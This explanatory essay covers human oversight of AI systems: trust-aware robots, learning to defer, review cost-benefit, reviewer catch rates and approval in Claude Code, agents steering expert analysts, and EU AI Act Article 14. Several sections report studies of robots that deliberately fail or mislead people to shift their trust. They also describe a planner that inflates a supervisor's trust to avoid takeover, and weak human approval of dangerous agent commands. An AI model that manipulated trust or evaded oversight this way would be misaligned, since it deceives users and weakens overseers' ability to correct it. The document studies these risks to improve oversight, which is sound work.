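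Chen and colleagues compared this robot with one that ignored trust and went for the glass first. In an online experiment, 201 people watched videos of the robot and stepped in to save the glass 31% less often when it moved the bottles first. In a laboratory experiment with 20 people and a real robot, they stepped in 71% less often. The team scored significantly more points in both experiments. Average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two robots, so the gain seems to have come from leaving the glass until trust had grown.

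The robot always succeeded in these experiments, so every intervention was a mistake. The researchers also computed what it should do if it would drop the glass nine times in ten and could fail on purpose with any object. In that plan, it first reaches for the fish can to see whether the person steps in. If she doesn't, it infers that she trusts it too much and deliberately fails with the bottles so that she will take over when it reaches for the glass. The researchers tested this plan only in simulations, where it averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one designed to maximise trust.

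### The charge of manipulation

A robot that drops bottles on purpose misleads the person it works with, even if she ends up with an unbroken glass. More generally, any system that can raise or lower trust can do so whether or not the change is deserved.

There is some evidence that people are easy to influence in this way. In *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021), people played a search-and-rescue game with a simulated robot and decided each round whether to accept its results before seeing them. One version of the robot lost points in every round, but after it apologised and promised to do better, the number of people accepting its results rose from 10 to 18. Another version gained points in every round, but after it announced that it would do badly in the next one, the number fell from 23 to 13. In both cases, people began to ignore the messages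 after about two rounds. The study was small and preliminary, but it suggests that a cue can move trust in the wrong direction as easily as in the right one.

One defence of trust management, that it serves both the person and the robot, holds only if they have the same goal, as Chen and colleagues assume. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) analyses a robot and a person who both want plates on the table but would each prefer the other to carry them. If the person knows the robot's goal, the robot carries all four plates. If she is trusting and doesn't know its goal, the robot brings only one, she concludes that carrying plates takes the robot a lot of effort, and she brings two herself. The robot's payoff rises from 2.4 to 2.8 and hers falls from 4 to 2, with one plate fewer on the table. The robot misled her because that was the best plan for its goal, given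 how it predicted she would respond, and not because anyone had programmed it to deceive her. Losey and Sadigh see a possible use for this in assistive robots, whose users can become too dependent on help, but those users might still object to being misled.

Designers can try to remove the incentive by changing the reward. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scans 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to wear heavy protective gear. If the robot is programmed to assume that a distrustful person does the opposite of what it recommends, its best plan is to give her bad advice and drive her trust down further, because someone who reliably does the opposite is as easy to steer as someone who obeys. The researchers added a bonus, which shrank as the mission went on, for recommendations that turned out to be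 right. This largely stopped the manipulation, except near the end, when little future trust was at stake. But when trust started low and distrustful people did do the opposite, the bonus lowered the team's average score from −768 to −833 in one set of simulations.

Even without any bonus, the program did not manipulate people when it assumed that a distrustful person would use her own judgement. So whether a system manipulates people can depend on an assumption about their psychology that users never see.

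In *Getting to Know One Another* (2020), a robot and a person calibrated their beliefs about each other's intentions and abilities, and both trust and team performance rose. This suggests that a robot can often manage trust by showing people what it can do. Perkins and colleagues add that a robot should sometimes not try to change a person's trust, for example when the person refuses its help out of frustration rather than doubt about its ability.

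The objection seems decisive against false evidence but much weaker against true evidence presented in a helpful order. Moving the bottles first shows the person something real about the robot, and would probably still work if she knew why it had started with them. Dropping the bottles on purpose would not work if she knew the reason. It would also leave her with about the right trust in the robot for the glass but far too little for the bottles, so her trust would lack what Lee and See call specificity.

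A robot that doesn't deceive its supervisor can still weaken oversight if its program penalizes interventions. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) applies similar planning to a robot whose human supervisor can take over, for instance when her trust is low. If the planner's estimate of the robot's ability is too high, the robot may build up her trust and so prevent the takeover that would have exposed the error.

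### Learning to defer

Okamura and Yamada's system must estimate whether the person or the machine is more likely to succeed. A system with that estimate could skip the cue and assign the task directly. Researchers call this learning to defer, because the system learns from past cases when to leave a decision to a person.

If all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to send a case to the person when

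P(person is right | x) > the highest value of P(y | x)

x is the information the system has about the case and y is a possible answer, so the right-hand side is the highest probability the machine assigns to any answer. The table shows the rule applied to two emergency calls.

| | Call A | Call B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's probability of "urgent" | 70% | 40% |
| Machine's probability of "not urgent" | 30% | 60% |
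| Dispatcher's chance of being right | 85% | 55% |
| Who decides | Dispatcher | Machine |

The machine keeps call B, although it is less confident about that call, because the dispatcher would probably do worse. If the probabilities are accurate, the team will be right on (85 + 60) / 2 = 72.5% of such calls, compared with 65% for the machine alone and 70% for the dispatcher alone. A simpler rule that sent her only the call the machine was less confident about would be right on (70 + 55) / 2 = 62.5%, worse than either alone.

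Human time also costs money. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) subtracts that cost from the value of a human decision. It also trains the machine jointly with the router, the component that assigns cases, so that the machine can concentrate on cases where it adds most to what people can do. The table shows total rewards in a test on scientific texts that five online workers had labelled. A correct label was worth 1.

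| Cost of each human decision | People alone | Machine alone | Team with deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 250.3 |
| 0.1 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 239.7 |
| 0.3 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 230.3 |

Deferral helped when human decisions had a moderate cost, mainly by saving people's time for the cases where a human decision was worth the cost. When human decisions were free, the team did no better than people alone, and when they were expensive, it did about as well as the machine alone. The price a company puts on its staff's time therefore affects how many cases a person sees.

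### Unfamiliar cases and a detector that misses them

The deferral rule depends on two estimates, and a distribution shift can make both unreliable. The machine may be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar case, and the router has no data on how people handle such cases. Gao and colleagues therefore put an out-of-distribution detector in front of the router. It compares each new case with the training data, sends unfamiliar ones straight to a person, and passes the rest to the router.

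If the detector misses an unfamiliar case, the router treats it as an ordinary one and may leave it to the machine. In the previous section's example, the detector missed 30 of 100 unfamiliar cases, and the machine was wrong on 12 of those 30. A person still looks at all 30 if the detector only adds warnings, but if the router leaves them to the machine, nobody does, and all 12 errors go through.

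A more sensitive detector would miss fewer unfamiliar cases but send more familiar ones to people, who may do worse on them than the machine. Gao and colleagues suggest adjusting the sensitivity with data collected after release. Their design also depends on people handling unfamiliar cases better than the machine, and they cite research in which four-year-olds recognised unusual images better than a leading AI system. But people do not have this advantage in every task. Liu's participants never beat the model by a statistically significant margin on unfamiliar cases, so sending a case to a person does not necessarily lead to a better decision.

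### Letting people set the limits in advance

People can also decide which cases a system may handle before it goes into use. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* with a model that detects abusive comments on social media. Moderators often write keyword rules, which catch every comment that contains a certain word, including harmless ones. Under conditional delegation, a person searches past comments for a word, looks at the model's predictions for them, and adds the word to a list if the model seems reliable on those comments. The system then reports a comment only if it contains a listed word and the model classifies it as abusive.

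In an experiment with 240 online workers, the workers' rules raised the model's precision, the share of reported comments that were abusive. With a model trained on comments from the same community, the combination was more precise than either the model or keyword rules alone. With a model trained on different data, the combination still improved on the model, but was no better than keyword rules alone.

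Conditional delegation makes the limits visible, and a moderator can change them without retraining the model. But a rule can only use features that someone thought to check. In this design, the system also ignored abusive comments that contained none of the listed words, so high precision is a poor measure of how much abuse it missed.

### What gets lost when a system combines predictions

Instead of choosing between the person and the machine, a system could ask both and combine their answers. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that combining the answers loses something important.

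One way to describe the skill of a person or machine is by the groups of cases they can tell apart. A predictor is calibrated for a set of groups if its probabilities match how often each answer is right within each group. An expert distinguishes many small groups and knows the risk in each.

Suppose a doctor can distinguish two equally common groups of patients that look the same to a machine. In one group 90% have a disease, and in the other 60% do. She answers "disease" for both because it is the likelier answer in each. A program that receives only her answer can't separate the groups, so the best it can do is give every patient a probability of 75%, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. In Nalisnick's model, people's answers vary at random in line with their beliefs, but the program still can't tell from an answer how likely the person thought it was. The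 program does receive the machine's full probabilities, so it can stay calibrated for the groups the machine distinguishes, but generally not for those the person distinguishes.

Combining a machine's judgment with a person's can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a machine correctly gives a patient an 80% chance of disease, which means odds of 4 to 1. A radiologist who is right 80% of the time looks at the same scan and says "disease". A program that treats the two opinions as independent will multiply the odds by 4, giving 16 to 1, or a 94% chance. If the radiologist noticed nothing that the machine had missed, the chance is still 80%.

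Nalisnick and colleagues found signs of this in data from 145 people who had classified photographs. When they varied the machine's calibration, the best-calibrated version never produced the best combined predictions. In a test on skin lesions, the machine used the image, while a simulated human used only the patient's age, sex and the lesion's location. There, the best-calibrated machine did produce the best combined predictions. Combining predictions therefore works better when the human and the machine use different information.

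### When the person knows something the system cannot observe

When a system delegates a case to the doctor, she makes the whole decision, so she can use everything she knows. But the router must choose which cases to send her, and Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the router makes as few errors as possible only if it can separate the cases where the person is better from those where the machine is better. If an expert makes finer distinctions between cases, the router may have to make them too. At the extreme, the router would hold so much information about the doctor's judgements that the system might no longer need her.

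The router can't meet this demand at all if the dispatcher relies on information the system doesn't have. Suppose 100 emergency calls look alike to the system. The dispatcher recognises the place the caller describes in 40 of them, and she is right on 95% of those and 55% of the other 60. The machine is right on 75% of each group.

| How the system assigns the 100 calls | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
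| All to the dispatcher | 71 |
| All to the machine | 75 |
| To the dispatcher only when she recognises the place | 83 |

The router can't identify which places she will recognise, so it can use only her average accuracy of 71%. Because this is lower than the machine's 75%, the router gives every call to the machine, which is the correct choice based on the averages. The team makes eight fewer correct decisions than it could have. Data from more past calls would not help, because it would only confirm the 71%. The loss would disappear if she were better than the machine at both kinds of call, or worse at both, because comparing averages would then give the right choice every time.

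The router would have to predict what she would notice in a case before she had looked at it. She could provide this information herself, but then she would have to look at every case, and automatic routing would save her much less time.

This limits how far an organisation can automate the decision to involve a person. A router can send people the cases that its data marks as doubtful, but it can't pick out a case that looks routine in the data and would look wrong to someone who knows the street, the patient or the software project. Human oversight is especially valuable in those cases, because no other part of the system has the missing information. Adding some of that information to the system's inputs would help, and so would letting people take over cases that the router hasn't sent them, provided they have some way of seeing those cases.

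Nalisnick and colleagues suggest combining human and system predictions when people know a lot that the system can't observe. This uses people's knowledge, if imperfectly, but it requires a person to answer every case, which is the work that deferral is meant to save.

The proofs show that a loss can exist, but they don't measure how large it is in any workplace. They assume that the person and the machine are both calibrated, which is hard to check, and the researchers did not test the delegation results with real people. A router may still do better than the person or the machine alone. But its record will not show what it missed, because the organisation never learns what the dispatcher would have noticed in calls that went to the machine.

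## How much oversight the remaining gap requires

Even after a team calibrates its trust in a machine and routes cases, some of the machine's errors remain for people to find. Checking every output is not always worthwhile, because reviewers cost money, miss errors, and overrule some correct answers. The right amount of checking depends mainly on how often the machine is wrong in use and how many of those errors a reviewer would catch.

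### When review pays for itself

Suppose a person looks at each output before it takes effect and either lets it stand or replaces it. She prevents a loss when the machine is wrong and she corrects it, and causes one when the machine is right and she overrules it. Her review is worth doing if, on average,

e × c × L > (1 − e) × w × L + k

- e is the machine's error rate.
- c is the share of errors that she corrects, or her catch rate.
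- w is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrules.
- L is the loss from a wrong final decision.
- k is the cost of reviewing one output.

Suppose a wrong decision causes a loss of 100 and a review causes a loss of 1, and the reviewer catches half of the errors and wrongly overrules 2% of the correct outputs. The table shows the average result per output at two error rates.

| | Error rate 4% | Error rate 10% |
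|---|---|---|
| Gain from corrected errors | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Loss from wrong overrides | 1.92 | 1.80 |
| Cost of the reviewer's time | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Net result of review | −0.92 | +2.20 |

Review is worthwhile only if the error rate is above about 5.8%. If the rate is 4% in tests but 10% in use, a team that trusts the tests will drop a review it needs. Over 1,000 outputs in use, the reviewer would have corrected 50 errors and introduced 18, and the time she spent would have been equivalent to another ten errors.

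The catch rate matters as much as the error rate. Even at a 10% error rate, this review is not worth doing if she catches fewer than 28% of the errors.

A single error rate can also hide which calls need review. The ambulance machine was wrong on 2% of clear calls and 30% of noisy ones. With the same costs and catch rate, reviewing a clear call loses 1.96 on average, and reviewing a noisy one gains 12.6. If 40% of calls are noisy, reviewing every call gains 3.9 per call, while reviewing only the noisy ones gains 5.0, averaged over all calls. A manager who relied on the 3.4% error rate from testing would review nothing.

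The inequality assumes that a wrong override does as much harm as a machine error, but wrong overrides often do less. If the reviewer's mistakes only send out unneeded ambulances, at a cost of 10 each, her review is already worthwhile at an error rate of 4%, because it gains 2.00 and costs 1.19.

### Measuring the error rate after release

A team can estimate the current error rate by checking a random sample of outputs against the right answers, taken for example from what later happened to the patient. If 300 randomly chosen cases contain no errors, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1% (the 3/n rule). A machine with a 1% error rate would get through 300 cases without an error only about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300).

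This result holds only for the mix of cases in the sample and the version of the machine that produced the outputs. If 5% of the ambulance calls were noisy that month, the sample contains about 15 noisy calls, so the result is weak evidence about a month in which 40% are noisy. An update to the machine can also bring new errors, as Marvin's did. A shift in the mix of cases or an update therefore requires a new sample.

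The people who check the sample must also be able to recognise an error. If they recognise only half of all errors and find none in 300 cases, the error rate could be as high as about 2%, not 1%. If they recognise one in seven, it could be as high as about 7%. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment could not have relied on their own judgement to check the aid, because its advice was drawing them away from correct answers. They would have needed an independent test of each patient's heart.

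Random selection also matters because complaints and cases that users flag overrepresent the errors that people notice. If a system defers doubtful cases to people, the sample has to include cases the system decided itself.

A sample that contains some errors is consistent with a range of error rates. If 12 of 300 cases are wrong, the error rate is probably between 2% and 7%. That range includes the break-even point of 5.8%, so the team can't tell whether to review. If 30 are wrong, the range is about 7% to 14%, which is entirely above the break-even point, so the team should review.

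A team that checks more cases notices a change in the error rate sooner. Suppose a machine handles 1,000 cases a day, and the team has stopped reviewing them because the error rate was 4%. Each retrospective check costs 5 and prevents no loss in that case, since the decision has already taken effect. If the error rate rises to 10%, the team loses 2,200 a day until it notices and resumes review. If it needs 300 new cases to notice the rise, collecting them takes 30 days at ten checks a day and three days at 100. The faster schedule costs an extra 450 a day and saves 27 × 2,200 = 59,400 each time the error rate rises this way, so it saves money overall if such rises happen more often than about once every 130 days.

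### Attention and skill

Both calculations treat the reviewer's catch rate as fixed, but the work of reviewing can change it. In the 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating most of a job leaves operators with whatever the designers could not automate. Operators get little practice at the work, spend long hours on tiring monitoring, and must step in during rare emergencies. They therefore need more training than they did before the job was automated.

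Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe how a person's attention fades during a long session and their skill fades over months of doing less of the underlying work. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, also note that fatigue and mental load make people less vigilant.

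The evidence for lost skill is less direct. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns critical thinking, learning or essay writing, and some of it is early or self-reported. They also cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. Usage data from Anthropic suggest why losing skill would matter. People who knew their subject succeeded more often with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings. But this compares different people, so it doesn't show what happens when someone falls out of practice.

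If attention and skill do decline, a better machine reduces the value of review in two ways, because there are fewer errors to catch and the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. Suppose the machine's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, and the reviewer, who now sees fewer errors, catches 30% of them instead of half. Her corrections are worth 1.5 per output instead of 5, and the review still costs 2.9, so it makes sense to stop reviewing every case. But if the error rate later climbs back to 10%, the team will restart the review with someone who catches 30% of errors. Her corrections will then be worth 3 per output, barely more than the review costs.

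To protect these abilities, Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI. They also propose that organisations plant known errors among the AI's outputs to see whether reviewers catch them.

Planting errors gives the catch rate for the inequality. If a reviewer catches 50 of 100 planted errors, her catch rate is 50%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Random samples give the error rate, and rechecking her overrides shows how often she was wrong to intervene. The planted errors must resemble real ones, or the measured catch rate will be misleading. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that measuring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge performance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure.

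### How an AI label changes corrections

A reviewer's catch rate can also depend on who she thinks made the error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise, a list of which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The proposed mark was too harsh for exercises with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and too lenient for those with only one, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomly attributed the proposal to a colleague or an AI system, and the teachers then gave their own mark.

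| Average distance from the fair mark | Proposal from a colleague | Proposal from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed mark too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Proposed mark too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points, or 22%. The raw averages in the table differ by about 14%. For lenient marks, the label made no statistically significant difference.

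The label's effect is small compared with the errors that teachers did not correct under either label. The proposed marks were three points off, and the teachers' own marks were still one and a half to two points off on average, even though the list of correct answers made the fair mark easy to work out. Real grading is harder, but teachers also have more reason to be careful with it than in a survey that gave half a euro to charity.

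Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' views of the AI's ability and responsibility. This explanation is doubtful because the teachers reported these views after giving their marks and, on average, rated the AI as less able than a colleague, even when its mark was harsh. The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups are uncertain.

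One overall catch rate can hide a bias. A school that planted only lenient errors in an AI's marking would not learn that its teachers were more willing to accept marks that were too low than marks that were too high.

### Beating the machine and the person

An organisation can hold human review to two standards. The reviewer and the machine together should do better than the machine alone, or the reviewer adds nothing to accuracy. They should also do no worse than the reviewer alone, or the machine is making the reviewer's decisions worse. Gonzalez and colleagues use the term complementarity for teams that outperform both.

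With the same symbols as before,

team accuracy = (1 − e) × (1 − w) + e × c

If the machine is right on 90% of cases, and the reviewer corrects half of its errors but wrongly overrules 2% of its correct answers, the team is right on 93.2%, which is better than the machine alone. If the reviewer would have been right on 85% by herself, the team also does better than she would alone, so it meets both standards. If she would have been right on 95%, the team does worse than she would alone, and the organisation should consider letting her work without the machine. When the machine's own accuracy is 96%, the same review raises it only to 96.1%.

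In the earlier experiments, the quiz teams met both standards, at least when compared with a typical AI teammate. The physicians with the failing heart-sound aid met only the first. Liu's participants never significantly beat their model.

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to lose accuracy on decisions and gain on tasks that involved creating something. They also tended to gain where people were better than the AI and lose where the AI was better. The experiments used older systems, but if the last pattern still holds, teams will find it harder to outperform the AI alone as AI improves. In their 2026 review, Gonzalez and colleagues still describe the evidence as mixed and dependent on context.

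Accuracy alone is not enough to judge a team, because some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases. One costs 10,000 and the rest cost 100 each, for a total of 19,900. Adding a reviewer, who catches the disastrous error, leaves the team with 150 errors at 100 each, for a total of 15,000. The team is less accurate than the machine, but the review is worthwhile if it costs less than 4,900. A manager would have to know that the reviewer can recognise the disastrous error, which is hard to establish when such errors almost never happen.

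### Approving an agent's actions one by one

AI agents make review harder because they take many actions during one task. For a long time, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action, such as running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

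A test with a known right answer is more informative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks, and partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate did not change.

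With the illustrative costs used earlier, review by someone who catches 13.6% of errors breaks even only when the machine is wrong on 19% of its actions. If the reviewer catches 5% of errors, the break-even error rate is 43%.

Adding human approval to the automated check would have helped very little. The check let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and testers refused six of those. Together, they would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. A second reviewer's overall catch rate therefore matters less than how many of the first reviewer's misses she catches.

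Anthropic sells the product and used this evidence to justify a new default, in which the automated check replaces most approval requests. The testers were also not protecting their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the check stops safe ones. Anthropic also reports data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In that data, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained severe harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

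Even allowing for all this, 13.6% is so low that routine approval looks like a weak safeguard. But users engage more with larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those users surely preferred another approach rather than finding an error, but the rejections show that people are reading the plans.

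Developers often use people's reactions to train their models. Mitchell and colleagues are also concerned that if tired users approve whatever looks fluent and confident, training could favour agents whose plans are easy to approve over agents whose plans are sound. Their paper doesn't show that this has happened, but the possibility gives developers a reason not to treat an approval as proof that somebody checked the plan.

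### Monitoring and interrupting

People can also let an agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users of Claude Code appear to do this more than new users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

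Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still actively monitor the agent. That is plausible, since people who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more. But not every interruption catches an error. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who approve each action also have less need to interrupt. The data don't show how many harmful actions either group missed.

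These figures are also consistent with Mitchell and colleagues' argument, since a user can learn over hundreds of sessions when an agent needs watching and still become less attentive during each session. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that a person has to follow as they happen. The rising interruption rate partly supports the objection, but the falling catch rate in Anthropic's test suggests that adaptation has limits.

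The choice between approval and monitoring depends largely on whether somebody can undo the action. Suppose an agent is wrong on 1% of its actions, and each approval takes one minute. If the user can reverse an error in 10 minutes, even a perfect reviewer would save an average of only 0.1 minutes per action, which is less than the approval takes. If the error is irreversible and as harmful as losing 1,000 minutes, approval is worth the time only if the reviewer catches more than 10% of errors.

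| Catch rate for irreversible actions | Gain per approval | Cost per approval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 1 |
| 17% | 1.7 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1 |

Approval is worthwhile at the catch rate Anthropic's testers had early in a session, but not at their rate after 50 requests. So asking people to approve every action wastes their time on harmless ones and can make them worse at stopping the few that matter. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions by agents on its public API were irreversible. If only irreversible actions required approval, people would review about eight of every 1,000 actions at that rate.

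Since people can't approve every step of a long task, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes human decisions at set points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Between those points, people would monitor the agent, review its work in batches or use other AI systems to help. An organisation could relax the requirements for an agent that has proved reliable.

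This seems a better use of people's attention than constant approval, but if the system classes a dangerous action as harmless, the action will go ahead without a human decision. Claude itself produced the 0.8% estimate, and Anthropic could not see everything its customers' systems did. A good record can also go out of date for the same reasons as a test score, so an organisation that relaxes approval after 300 clean tasks should restore it when the tasks or the model change.

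Monitoring works only if someone is watching and has time to act. Anthropic discovered the incidents in its security exercises only afterwards, although the runs had lasted many hours. An agent that can do irreversible harm in seconds needs a check before it takes such an action, because a person who notices the problem a minute later cannot prevent the harm.

### When the agent's choice is defensible

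An agent can influence people without making an error. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, such as what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), the paper behind that article, tested this assumption with 50 people experienced in causal analysis, which uses data to estimate the effect of something.

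The participants used Claude Code to analyse data about an advice programme for farmers and then recommended whether to extend or end it. The analysis required them to make four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity. Each decision had two defensible options. Hidden instructions told the agent to favour one option, chosen at random, and to make the best honest case for it.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They mostly remembered their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

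According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, in 77% of decisions the agent stated its view before the participant had taken a position. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When participants already had a view and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

The influence on the final recommendation is less certain. Telling the agent to favour extending or ending the programme shifted recommendations by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a study of this size. In an exploratory analysis, however, the agent's randomly assigned preferences predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. People can apparently steer a conclusion through earlier choices of method without arguing for the conclusion.

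This can't all be called over-reliance, because both options were defensible. A participant with no strong view had little reason to reject a sound argument, and the study can't fully distinguish participants who were persuaded from those who just went along. The agent also had instructions to take a side, the study used only one task, and the participants knew the methods but were new to the subject. Nearly a third had at most two years of analysis experience.

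KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned preferences chose the same five options in 91% of runs. This result still matters for oversight, because a reviewer who looks for mistakes will find none. If many teams use that agent and accept its choices, their conclusions may agree because of the agent, not because the evidence supports only one conclusion. A reader would take their agreement as independent confirmation, and the analysts' own explanations would rarely reveal the common source.

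An organisation can make this influence visible by having analysts record their preferred method before they consult the agent, then ask it for the best case for each option. Cognitive forcing did not help physicians detect a failing aid, but the task here is easier because the organisation only needs to see where an analyst's view came from, not whether the agent is right.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

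The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and policing. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
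- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

A separate article requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

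These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment moved the date for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Other high-risk systems, such as those built into regulated products, have until August 2028. The amendment did not change the oversight duties for Annex III systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time.

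The delay could be useful if organisations spend it finding out whether their overseers can do what Article 14 describes. Several of its requirements concern the power to intervene, which designers can provide with a stop button or a way to reverse a decision. Others concern what a person notices, which is harder to design for. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically meet them at each decision. The experiments support that objection. Most physicians in the heart-sound study did not report their aid's decline even when the researchers asked. They would have learned from a warning about automation bias that they might be trusting the aid too much, but not that its accuracy had fallen to zero.

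### Looking for failures across many users

One user rarely sees enough cases to detect a change in a machine's error rate. Suppose she handles 30 cases a month with the machine's help and catches half of its errors. If the error rate rises from 4% to 10%, she will catch an average of 1.5 errors a month instead of 0.6, a difference she could easily attribute to chance. A hundred such users would together catch 150 errors a month instead of 60, and an organisation that collected their reports would see the rise at once.

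User reports can fail to reveal that a machine is getting worse if users also become less attentive. If the machine's errors rise from 120 to 300 a month while the share users catch falls from 50% to 20%, users will report 60 errors in both months. Checking a random sample of cases against independently established answers would reveal the change, but an individual user has neither the time nor the records to do this.

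Providers and deployers can each detect failures that the other would miss. A provider sees how its system behaves for many customers and knows when it has changed the model, but it usually can't tell which outputs were right for a particular place. The Nairobi clinics' medical staff, for example, were better placed than a distant developer to recognise the false oxygen warning. Deployers can also find out what happened to their patients, pupils or customers. In a workable arrangement, the provider would announce updates and share known weaknesses, and the deployer would take a new sample after each update and report what it finds.

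In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that oversight depends on relationships between people as well as on one person's dealings with a machine. Professionals develop the judgement to question a system partly by talking to colleagues, and they may talk to them less if the system always has a confident answer. Developers need to learn how professionals work, and professionals can help them choose data and monitor models. Banks also includes the people affected by the decisions in these relationships.

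Those people can catch errors that reviewers let through. In the Greek experiment, teachers were more likely to leave an unduly harsh mark uncorrected when they thought an AI had given it. An easy appeals process would help correct such marks, because pupils have good reason to contest them, but it would do little about lenient marks, which pupils are unlikely to contest.

Moving detection to organisations has drawbacks. A small clinic may be unable to afford regular samples, and a provider has a commercial interest in finding that its system works. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever oversees a system should not benefit from approving its output, and the same reasoning supports outside audits of providers. Users may also check less if they believe someone else is watching.

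Users therefore need to keep the power to intervene, particularly when they know something that the system and its managers do not. A dispatcher who recognises the street a caller describes may be the only person able to correct the system in time. But she can't be expected to notice from her own few calls that its error rate has doubled. Her employer and the provider should detect the increase and tell her which calls to check.
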